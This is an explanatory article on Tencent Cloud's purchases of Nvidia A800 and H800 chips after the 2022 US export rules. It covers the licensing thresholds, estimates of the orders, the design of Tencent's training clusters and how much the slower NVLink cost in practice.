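# Tencent Cloud's purchases of Nvidia A800 and H800 chips after the October 2022 US export rules

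## The October 2022 rule and why the A800 and H800 were allowed

Tencent Cloud is the cloud computing business of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. It rents out servers, storage and clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI models. After October 2022 it bought two models of Nvidia GPU, the A800 and the H800. Nvidia made them for China because the United States no longer let it sell its leading data-centre GPUs, the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022), there without a licence. The A800 and H800 do the arithmetic that AI relies on as fast as the originals, but they exchange data with other chips more slowly. For about a year, that difference made them legal to sell in China without a licence.

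The exchange of data between GPUs matters because no single GPU can train a large model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 1,340 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill seventeen GPUs, and seventeen GPUs would take far too long to do the calculations for training. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

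Engineers can divide such a job in several ways, all of which require the GPUs to exchange data. They can give every GPU a copy of the model and a different batch of text, and the GPUs then pool their corrections after each step. They can put successive layers of the model on successive GPUs, which pass results down the line. They can also split a single layer across GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism, which requires the GPUs to combine partial results at layer after layer. Tensor parallelism moves so much data that it becomes extremely slow on GPUs without NVLink, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

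NVLink is Nvidia's fast link between the GPUs inside one server. Data travels between servers over a separate network. Nvidia (2020) put the A100's NVLink at almost ten times the speed of PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. But according to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021), an A100 can perform about 480 operations in the time NVLink takes to move one byte, and about 5,800 in the time a 200-gigabit link between servers does. A GPU with fewer operations than that to perform on each byte has to wait for data. A government that wants to hold back large AI systems can therefore limit how fast each chip calculates, how fast the chips exchange data, or both.

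### From the August letter to the H800

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The order came in an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS can send such a letter to a single company when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use. It rarely does so, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). Nvidia's rival AMD reported a similar order for its MI250 chip but not its MI100 (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*).

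Two days before the letter, Nvidia had given investors a sales forecast for the quarter. About $400 million of those forecast sales was now at risk if Chinese customers would not buy other Nvidia products instead, finanzen.at (2022) reported. Nvidia soon disclosed in a second filing that it could continue developing the H100 and using its Hong Kong facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

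According to Nvidia's first filing, which Mejia quotes at length in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the licence requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and "chip-to-chip I/O performance", the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. This matters for the history of the A800 because Nvidia therefore knew by the end of August that a chip falling short of the A100 on either measure would not need a licence.

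On 7 October, BIS issued a rule that applied to every chipmaker. Its entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090 in the US export control list, took effect on 21 October. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, which mattered for Nvidia because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its GPUs. In most cases BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. When asked about the August letters at a public briefing, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration at BIS, said that BIS could not comment on whether it had sent any such letters and that the October rule now governed (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

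A month later Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a replacement, the A800, which Chinese server makers were already advertising in their machines. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip "went into production in Q3" (Lee, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). Production began before the October rule if Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, or within weeks of the rule if it meant its own fiscal quarter, which ended in October. Either way, Nvidia probably designed the chip to meet the limits in the August letter. The chip also needed little redesign. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) gives the speed of NVLink as the only difference between the A100 and the A800, and Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee interviewed, thought the new chip looked like "a repackaged A100".

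The H800 followed in March 2023. An Nvidia spokesman said the cloud units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that Chinese startups building language models could look forward to excellent Nvidia-based services from those three clouds.

### The test in 3A090

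The 2022 text of 3A090 required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions at once (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

- **Transfer rate.** The chip could exchange 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more with other chips. The figure adds up all inputs and outputs in both directions and leaves out traffic to the chip's own volatile memory.
- **Performance score.** The chip scored 4,800 or more, where the score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

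Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying a chip's speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can often process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip scored differently for different kinds of arithmetic, the highest score counted.

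Under two technical notes, the sum uses the highest speeds that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, but only those for "dense" matrices. Nvidia's recent GPUs can double their advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a matrix (a table of numbers), and BIS did not count that doubling.

For the A100, Nvidia (2021) claims 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4 per cent above the threshold. The same data sheet lists NVLink at 600 GB/s (300 GB/s each way, and the rule counts both directions), which is exactly the transfer threshold. BIS evidently set the thresholds so that the A100 would just meet them. The A800 performs the same number of operations per second and so has the same score, but its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, below the transfer threshold.

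The H100 far exceeds both thresholds. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the server version, counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Without that speedup, the rate is 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the performance threshold. The chip's NVLink connection runs at 900 GB/s.

Early press reports gave the H800 a much slower link than it has. Tom's Hardware put it at 300 GB/s, based on a Reuters source in the Chinese chip industry who had said that Nvidia cut the rate to about half. The 300 figure is half of 600 GB/s, the rate of the A100 and of the H100 sold as a plug-in card, but the server version of the H100 runs at 900 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers who used 2,048 H800s, gives 400 GB/s for the server version of the H800.

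Under 3A090, all of a GPU's connections counted, not just NVLink. Each of these chips also has a PCIe link, which carries 64 GB/s on the A100 and A800 and 128 GB/s on the H100. The table's totals include this link. The H800 figures assume the same PCIe link and 16-bit speed as the H100, since Zhao and colleagues describe cuts only to NVLink and 64-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Performance score | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total transfer (GB/s) | Licence needed under 3A090? |
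|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

The A800 and H800 both stay under 600 GB/s, even with PCIe included. NVLink consists of separate links of 50 GB/s each, twelve on the A100 and eighteen on the H100, so the 400 GB/s on the China versions is equivalent to eight links. By this arithmetic, Nvidia could have kept one more link on the H800, or two more on the A800, and still stayed under the limit.

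BIS had also guarded against sales of fast chips slowed down in software by applying the entry to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate. Nvidia seems to have been responding to that phrase when it told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

The chips remained on the export control list even though they passed the test. The same rule created a lower category, 3A991.p, for any chip that performs 8 trillion operations per second or more, a level the A800 far exceeds. That category required a licence for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not for China.

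### What BIS wanted to prevent

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mostly military reasons for the rule. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous military systems, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited surveillance with AI tools that monitor and track citizens without regard for their rights, and China's progress towards exascale supercomputers, which can perform about a billion billion operations per second.

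None of this describes a company that rents servers to app developers, and Tencent was not among the 28 Chinese organisations on which the rule placed extra restrictions. BIS justified covering such companies by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. BIS held that this policy makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in military use. If exporters cannot tell which buyers will put chips to military use, the government has to restrict the chips themselves, so 3A090 sets numerical limits for chips and does not describe forbidden customers.

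Supercomputers got a clause of their own, which applied whether or not a chip met the thresholds in 3A090. Exporters needed a licence for chips that they knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined that as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

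This clause may explain an odd feature of the H800. Besides slowing its NVLink, Nvidia reduced its 64-bit arithmetic speed, and Zhao and colleagues attribute both cuts to regulatory compliance. Scientists need 64-bit precision for simulations, such as those of nuclear explosions, where small rounding errors build up. AI training needs only 16 bits or fewer, and DeepSeek did much of its own at 8, so the 64-bit cut mattered little to a buyer like Tencent. 3A090 did not require this cut, because the H100's best 64-bit speed, which Nvidia gives as 67 trillion operations per second, yields a score of only 4,288, and the rule counted only a chip's highest score. The cut makes more sense under the definition of a supercomputer. About 1,500 H100s in one room reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. With 64-bit speed reduced, a builder would instead reach the 32-bit limit first, at about 3,000 chips, if the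 H800 kept the H100's 32-bit speed. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and Nvidia said only that its 800-series chips complied fully with the rules.

A joint test of speed and linkage makes sense for the large systems that BIS had in mind. Weapons simulations and large AI models both need many fast, well-connected chips working as one machine. Testing speed alone would also have restricted powerful chips that people mostly use singly, such as those in high-end gaming computers, and testing linkage alone would have restricted the switching chips that direct traffic in ordinary data centres and calculate very little. Kendler said that BIS had scoped the measures narrowly, to spare commercial trade as far as it could. Lam's view of the A800 somewhat supports this reasoning, since he called the slower link a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together.

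The rule's weakness was that it covered only chips that met both the performance and the transfer-rate thresholds, so a manufacturer could escape it by lowering either one. For Nvidia, the transfer rate was plainly the easier one to give up. The H800 kept a performance score more than three times the threshold, and 3A090 set no limit on how many a customer could buy. This is hard to reconcile with the aim Kendler stated at the same briefing, to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in such technologies. How much the slower link hindered a buyer in practice depends on how well its engineers could work around it. BIS seems to have had doubts from the start, since it used the rule to ask the public whether a broader or different control on these chips was warranted. A year later it dropped the transfer-rate condition, and Nvidia told investors that the amended 3A090 covered the A800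 and the H800.

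## What Tencent and its rivals ordered in 2023

The strongest evidence that Tencent Cloud bought these chips is still the Nvidia spokesman's statement to Reuters in March 2023, which listed Tencent Cloud among the H800's users. Nvidia knew its large customers and had no obvious reason to name one falsely. But the spokesman gave no quantities, and few H800s can have been running by then. Production began only that month, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance and Alibaba Place Massive GPU Orders with NVIDIA*, which summarises reporting by the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip sales, dates the first shipments earlier, to late 2022.

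Any more precise figure for the size of the purchases comes from unnamed people or from analysts. Some counted orders and others counted chips sold or delivered, which may happen months before the chips are installed and running.

### The $5 billion report

The best-known figure, $5 billion, comes from the Financial Times' *China’s internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (2023), published on 9 August. It reported that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery in 2023, and had bought a further $4 billion of GPUs for delivery in 2024. According to Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says After Report Chinese Firms*, the newspaper attributed the $1 billion order to several people familiar with the matter and the $4 billion purchase to two people close to Nvidia. The larger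 figure therefore has fewer sources, though they may be better placed.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story. In a statement carried by The Sun Malaysia, its spokesman said that internet companies and cloud providers spend billions on data-centre components every year, "often placing orders many months in advance". The four buyers did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

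The Financial Times gave the motive as a rush to obtain chips for generative AI before the United States tightened its controls. The fear was reasonable. In late June the Wall Street Journal had reported that the Biden administration was considering a ban on unlicensed sales of even the A800, perhaps within weeks, as Li (2023), in *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips*, recounts. Experts also told Qian's outlet, Yicai, that new export controls generally left confirmed orders alone, which made it attractive to order early. (In October this proved wrong.)

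But early orders alone do not prove that the companies were stockpiling, because GPUs were scarce everywhere. Late in 2023, buyers of H100 servers were waiting 36 to 52 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. With waits that long, a company that wanted chips in mid-2024 had to order them in the summer of 2023, whether or not it expected a ban.

The first part of the order works out at $10,000 a chip. That is close to the expected price, since Pandaily gives $10,000 as Nvidia's price for the A100 and describes the A800 as slightly cheaper. Smaller buyers in China were paying much more. Li reports that in early July a dealer quoted more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an A800 in a bulk order, after a rise of 20 to 30 per cent in about a week. By late July, Li adds, distributors were reportedly asking 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for A800s and H800s,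 and in some cases 500,000 (about $70,000). An Alibaba Cloud source told LatePost that the largest companies mostly avoided this market because they negotiated directly with Nvidia and got volume discounts.

Nobody can calculate the number of chips in the second part without knowing the mix of models. At $10,000 each, $4 billion would buy 400,000 A800s. Epoch AI puts the price of an H800 at $25,000 to $35,000, so the same money would buy between 114,000 and 160,000 of those. According to the Financial Times' sources, the $4 billion included a ByteDance order for 70,000 A800s, to be shipped in 2024, for $700 million, again $10,000 each. The remaining $3.3 billion would buy 330,000 A800s or as few as 94,000 H800s.

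### Estimates of Tencent's purchases

Tencent's share of the $5 billion is not public. A good deal of evidence suggests that the four companies bought very different amounts, so an equal split of $1.25 billion each is not a sound estimate.

LatePost reported in June 2023 that ByteDance alone had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs that year, nearly as much as Nvidia's commercial GPU sales in China in 2022. A second cloud company, which LatePost did not name, had ordered at least 1 billion yuan's worth (about $140 million), according to TechNode (2023). The Financial Times' sources put all four companies' A800 orders for 2023 at $1 billion, which is compatible with the ByteDance figure if LatePost counted orders by the date they were placed and the Financial Times by the date of delivery. ByteDance's 70,000 A800s for 2024 would then belong to LatePost's total but not to the $1 billion.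 LatePost's count of ByteDance's chips, 100,000 A100s and H800s, also included both delivered and pending chips.

The market research firm TrendForce estimated what share of the AI servers bought worldwide in 2022 went to Tencent and to its rivals, as TechPowerUp reported. Omdia, another market research firm, estimated how many H800s some of these companies bought in 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year* (2023).

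| Company | Share of AI servers bought worldwide, 2022 (TrendForce) | H800s bought, 2023 (Omdia) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 6.2% | not listed |
| Tencent | 2.3% | 50,000 |
| Baidu | 1.5% | 30,000 |
| Alibaba | 1.5% | 25,000 |

TrendForce estimated that ByteDance bought more AI servers in 2022 than the other three companies combined. Those servers predate nearly all A800 and H800 sales, so the percentages don't show how the companies divided the $5 billion, though they make an equal division look unlikely.

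Omdia's 50,000 is the only published estimate of Tencent's H800 purchases among these figures. Tom's Hardware reported the same number as H100s bought in a single quarter. The chips cannot have been H100s, because Nvidia could not sell those to Tencent without a licence. The single quarter is also doubtful, since SiliconANGLE (2023) described Omdia's figures for Microsoft and Meta as the chips they would receive by the end of the year. If Tencent's figure also covers the whole year, it may be too high. Omdia published it in November, but Nvidia had to stop unlicensed H800 shipments to China on 23 October, so any deliveries Omdia expected after that date probably never took place. Neither Wallstreetcn nor Tom's Hardware explains how Omdia arrived at its numbers.

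At Epoch AI's prices, 50,000 H800s would have cost between $1.25 billion and $1.75 billion. This range is not an estimate of Tencent's share of the $5 billion, although its lower end happens to match an equal split among the four companies. The 2023 orders that the Financial Times described were for A800s and totaled only $1 billion for all four. If Omdia is roughly right, Tencent received a large number of H800s in 2023 in addition to those orders.

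Nvidia's accounts make this plausible. Its data-centre business took in about $29.1 billion between February and October 2023. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), filed that November, attributes 20 to 25 per cent of recent data-centre revenue to restricted products sold in China and the other countries covered by the new rules, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. That would be $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion over the nine months. Even if the other countries' purchases were substantial, Chinese customers must have bought well over $1 billion of A800s.

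National totals provide another check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have*, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers obtained about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the ban. Nvidia has never published separate sales figures for the two chips, so Epoch AI divided Nvidia's revenue in China by estimated prices. Its A800 price comes partly from the Financial Times story, so the A800 total is not independent evidence for that story.

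Epoch AI's H800 total is more useful for checking Omdia's estimates. Omdia estimates that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba together bought 105,000 H800s, which would leave only about 11,000 of Epoch AI's total for ByteDance and every other buyer in China, including the 2,048 on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Both sets of figures could be right, but only if ByteDance bought few H800s. Its reported 100,000 chips cost a little over $10,000 each if the order was not much above $1 billion, and at that price most of them must have been A100s or A800s. If ByteDance bought many more H800s than this allows, either Omdia's figures are too high or Epoch AI's total is too low. It seems safe to say that Tencent bought tens of thousands of H800s, but it is hard to be more exact.

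Tencent may not have had all of these chips running by the end of 2023. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer rather than the chips' eventual user. The manufacturer then has to build and ship the servers, and installing a cluster can take weeks or months more, as Epoch AI points out.

Tencent's accounts are of limited help here. Tencent's *Annual Report 2023* records a fall in bandwidth and server costs for the year, but that is compatible with the company having just bought tens of thousands of expensive GPUs. Companies normally spread the cost of a server over the years they use it (Nvidia uses four to five years), so even a very large purchase adds only a fraction of its price to the first year's costs, and savings elsewhere could easily have offset that.

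### The chips due in 2024

Most of the $4 billion of chips due in 2024 probably never reached the companies that had ordered them. When the United States announced on 17 October 2023 that the A800 and H800 would need licences, exporters expected to have until mid-November. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023), Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately. This left Nvidia only six days after the announcement to ship early, and neither the company nor the newspaper gave a figure for what it delivered in that time.

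The Wall Street Journal reported that orders worth more than $5 billion for delivery in 2024 were at risk. The Financial Times' $5 billion figure from August covered deliveries in both 2023 and 2024, of which $4 billion was for 2024. The companies may have ordered more in the meantime, or the Wall Street Journal may have counted more customers. Some of the money was also for a third chip, the L40S, which Chinese firms had ordered as a safeguard, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations*. This also makes it unreliable to convert the total into a number of A800s or H800s.

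Reports of the cancellations named Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, but not Tencent. The omission probably means little, because the South China Morning Post's *US chip maker Nvidia’s shares drop after report of cancelled China orders* named the three as examples of affected customers, and the Financial Times had listed Tencent among the buyers for 2024. After the ban, Alibaba and Tencent told Nvidia they would order far fewer chips in 2024 than they had planned when the banned models were available, according to a later Wall Street Journal report that TipRanks relayed. Tencent therefore had sizeable plans for 2024, although it may not have placed firm orders.

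Nvidia did not say publicly which orders it had cancelled. Its spokesman said it was working to allocate its chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere. In November it warned investors that sales to China and the other affected countries would fall sharply, and they did. In February 2024 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China now made up a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-centre revenue and would stay near that level in the following quarter, as Fortune (2024) reported. Data-centre revenue was about $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January, so 5 per cent would be about $900 million, including chips that needed no licence. In the previous quarter, China and the other affected countries had bought about $3 billion of the products that now required a licence.

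Fortune (2024) reported in December that Omdia estimated Tencent and ByteDance had each bought about 230,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia introduced for China after the ban. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* mentions both the H800 and the H20 as the versions Chinese companies bought, but by 2024 only the H20 was available without a licence. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an H20 does about 15 per cent as much arithmetic per second as an H800. If all 230,000 of Tencent's chips were H20s, they matched the calculating speed of roughly 34,000 H800s, fewer than the 50,000 that Omdia estimated Tencent had bought in 2023.

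## How Tencent built training clusters on the two chips

On 14 April 2023, a few weeks after Nvidia named it as an H800 customer, Tencent Cloud announced a new generation of its High-Performance Computing Cluster (HCC). An HCC is a set of GPU servers that a customer rents together, connected by a fast private network so that they can train one model. According to *面向大模型訓練,騰訊發佈超強算力集羣,性能提升三倍!*, a report of the announcement by the Hong Kong broker uSMART, the new version used H800s and was the first product for large models in China to do so.

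Each server holds eight H800s. Tencent designs the servers itself and calls them Star Lake (Xingxinghai in Chinese). This model is six rack units high, about 27 centimetres, and Tencent said its compact design raised rack density 30 per cent above what the industry could support.

The servers exchange data over Xingmai, a network that Tencent also designed. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read and write another's memory without going through the processor. Tencent runs RDMA over Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre standard, using a protocol called RoCE. DeepSeek used InfiniBand, a specialised alternative to Ethernet.

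Xingmai carries 3.2 terabits per second for each server. This is 400 GB/s in each direction at once, or 50 GB/s for each of the server's eight GPUs. Lv (2023), *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push*, and BestHub's *Tencent Cloud's Next-Generation HCC High-Performance Computing Cluster for Large Model Training*, a summary of a Tencent developer post, give the figure in terabytes instead of terabits, which makes it eight times too high.

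Storage also has to be fast, because several thousand servers may read the same training data at once. Tencent used its own file and object storage, which it claimed could transfer terabytes of data per second and handle tens of millions of reads and writes per second.

### The training software

Tencent's training software, Angel-PTM, is older than the H800 cluster. Tencent had used it for about a year when Nie, Xue and colleagues described it in *Angel-PTM* in March 2023. Its main purpose is to save memory. By their formulas, a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up about 2,750 GB during training, while a server with eight 40 GB A100s has 320 GB of GPU memory. Most of the 2,750 GB is the optimiser's data, which consists of a high-precision copy of every parameter and two running averages used to adjust it.

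Angel-PTM gives each GPU its own batch of text but only a slice of the model. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs send each other their slices of it. Data that does not fit on the GPUs goes into the server's ordinary memory or onto its solid-state drives, in fixed-size pages to prevent gaps from building up. The software also records when the training run first and last uses each piece of data, so it can start a transfer early, while the GPU is still calculating something else.

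Nie and colleagues chose this method over tensor parallelism mainly because it was easier for Tencent's researchers, many of whom did not know how to divide a model well. In one case, a 64-layer model trained more slowly on 72 GPUs than on 64. The choice happened to suit the A800 and H800, since tensor parallelism depends most heavily on NVLink. But sending slices of the model between GPUs also creates a lot of traffic, so Angel-PTM still needed fast links.

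In its largest test on the 175-billion-parameter model, Angel-PTM processed 3.12 times as much text per second on 768 GPUs as on 256. Throughput more than tripled because the extra memory allowed larger batches. These tests used A100s with full-speed NVLink, so they give little evidence of how Angel-PTM would perform on the A800 and H800, which have slower NVLink.

### What customers could rent

Tencent Cloud's *Release Notes* list two A800 clusters in beta testing in April. The H800 clusters were not open to customers then and appear in the notes only in August, also in beta. Chip supply may explain the delay. Nvidia had not started shipping H800s in high volumes by early May, according to Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023).

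The table uses data from Tencent Cloud's *Instance Specifications* to compare these clusters with the A100 cluster that Tencent also rented out. The last column divides each server's network speed among its eight GPUs.

| Cluster type | GPU | Beta testing | NVLink per GPU, both directions (GB/s) | Network per server | Network per GPU, each direction (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCCPNV4h | A100 | not listed | 600 | 100 gigabits/s | 1.6 |
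| HCCPNV4sn | A800 | April 2023 | 400 | 800 gigabits/s | 12.5 |
| HCCPNV4sne | A800 | April 2023 | 400 | 1.6 terabits/s | 25 |
| HCCPNV5 | H800 | August 2023 | 400 | 3.2 terabits/s | 50 |

A customer who moved from the A100 cluster to the faster A800 cluster lost a third of the NVLink speed but got sixteen times the network speed. The A800 cluster was probably better for models that needed many servers. Tencent's own researchers had less to gain, since the A100 servers in the Angel-PTM tests already had a network speed of 1.6 terabits per second.

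Tencent Cloud still listed both chips in February 2026, more than two years after the United States banned their sale to China. Customers needed Tencent's approval to buy access. In November 2025, Tencent released a new operating-system image for the A800 servers, which suggests that customers were still using them.

### What the slower NVLink cost

Because of the export rule, Nvidia slowed the connections between GPUs inside each server. The H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s on the H100. Tencent could still design the network between servers itself.

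Suppose the eight GPUs in a server each hold 1 GB of partial results and all need the sum. In a common method, the GPUs form a ring, and each GPU splits its data into eight pieces. In each of seven rounds, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. Each GPU then has one finished piece, and seven more rounds copy the finished pieces to all the other GPUs. Each GPU sends fourteen pieces of 0.125 GB, or 1.75 GB in total.

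At full speed this takes 3.9 milliseconds on H100s and 8.75 on H800s, or 2.25 times as long. (Real links are slower. Zhao and colleagues could use about 160 of the H800's 200 GB/s.)

The effect on training depends on what share of their time the GPUs spend on such exchanges. If the exchanges fill 15 per cent of a training step on H100s, and the GPUs cannot calculate in the meantime, the same step on H800s takes 85 + (15 × 2.25) = 118.75 per cent as long, or about 19 per cent longer. The slowdown from the A100 to the A800 is smaller, because the A800's NVLink is only a third slower. With the same 15 per cent share, a step would take 7.5 per cent longer.

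Industry experts told Reuters in May 2023 that the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks. In the example, a slowdown of that size would mean that exchanges take up 8 to 24 per cent of an H100 step, which seems plausible. But the experts were forecasting the performance of a chip that few people had yet used at scale.

The experts also warned that some costs could double. The slower NVLink could hardly cause that alone, since data exchanges between chips would have to take up 80 per cent of each training step on the H100. The experts may have been thinking of tasks that need unusually heavy communication, or counting other costs, such as the price of the chips. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, told Reuters that the AI companies the firm spoke to saw the handicap as "relatively small and manageable".

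### How software hides or avoids the traffic

The 19 per cent figure assumes that the GPUs sit idle during every exchange. Engineers can avoid much of this idle time, and the DeepSeek team has explained in detail how it did so on its H800s. Its servers resembled Tencent's, with eight GPUs and eight 400-gigabit network cards each. Zhao and colleagues write that the cards were meant to compensate for the H800's slower NVLink.

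DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. It also used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets the GPUs calculate on one part of the data while another part is in transit.

The design of the model also helped. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a token (a word or part of a word) passes through only eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to move between GPUs. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the network would have to carry it eight times.

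DeepSeek therefore restricted the choice so that the experts for any one token are in no more than four servers. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs inside. Each token then needs at most four network transfers instead of eight. NVLink carries more traffic as a result, but even the slowed version is about four times as fast as a network card. DeepSeek also halved the volume of data sent to the experts by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

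These methods have drawbacks. Up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, had to handle communication during training. The four-server limit also means a token cannot always go to the experts the model would otherwise have picked.

In *Astral*, a paper on the company's network for AI training, Tencent engineers Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that the GPUs keep calculating during all but about 15 per cent of communication time. When the engineers gave the top layer of the network less bandwidth, one type of exchange became up to 52 per cent slower, but training slowed by at most 3 per cent.

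If engineers could hide the same proportion of the NVLink exchanges in the example above, an H800 step would take about 3 per cent longer than an H100 step, rather than 19 per cent. They probably could not hide that much with tensor parallelism, because each calculation has to wait for the result of the exchange before it. The delay from the slower link therefore depended on the training method, and a company willing to rewrite its software could make it quite small.

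Tencent later worked on DeepSeek's software. DeepSeek had released DeepEP, its library for moving tokens between experts, but it was designed for InfiniBand and ran poorly on RoCE networks like Tencent's, according to Jiemian News' *Tencent's quiet collaboration with DeepSeek enhances AI model performance*. Tencent had been using mixture-of-experts models in its Hunyuan family since early 2024.

Tencent's engineers found that DeepEP left part of the capacity of two-port network cards unused and lost time waiting for instructions from the processor. TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open source framework DeepEP* (2025) reported that their changes doubled its performance on RoCE and raised it by 30 per cent on InfiniBand. Skilled teams were thus still finding gains from better software about two years after the H800 came to market.

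### Tencent's speed claims

Tencent's April 2023 announcement listed training times of 50, 11 and 4 days for a trillion-parameter Hunyuan language model, all on the same data.

Tencent had cut the training time from 50 days to 11 by October 2022, before Nvidia had confirmed that the A800 existed and months before it announced the H800. Tencent credited Angel-PTM, perhaps rightly, but training became 4.5 times as fast, and in their main comparisons Nie and colleagues found Angel-PTM at most 1.9 times as fast as rival software on the same number of GPUs. A separate technique, for models so large that they must be partly stored on solid-state drives, made one training run almost three times as fast. Tencent may have combined such gains or used more GPUs.

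The 4 days were the projected time for the same training on the new cluster. In the announcement, Tencent also described the cluster as three times as fast as its predecessor. Jiemian News' *Tencent launches new HCC* attributes that figure to Tencent's own tests.

Both claims are plausible, because the H800 does 16-bit arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100 or A800. If Tencent replaced each old GPU with one H800, the faster arithmetic alone could explain a threefold gain, and going from 11 days to 4 requires only a 2.75-fold gain. But the announcement gave no chip counts, so neither figure is a chip-for-chip comparison. The figures also don't show how much the H800's slower NVLink reduced performance, which would require a comparison with H100s.

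Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster* (2023) gives a total of 16 exaflops of AI computing power for all of Tencent Cloud (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the computing power of about 51,000 A100s, but it does not show how much of this capacity was used to train Hunyuan.

Tencent's claims for the network vary with the baseline. In April it said, with the same GPUs, Xingmai at 3.2 terabits gave a cluster 20 per cent more computing power than the previous network did. In June it claimed 40 per cent higher GPU utilisation and 30 to 60 per cent lower training costs, according to TechNode's *Tencent Cloud unveils high performance computing network* (2023). A 40 per cent rise in utilisation would cut the cost of GPU time by about 29 per cent, so the upper end of that range must include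 other savings.

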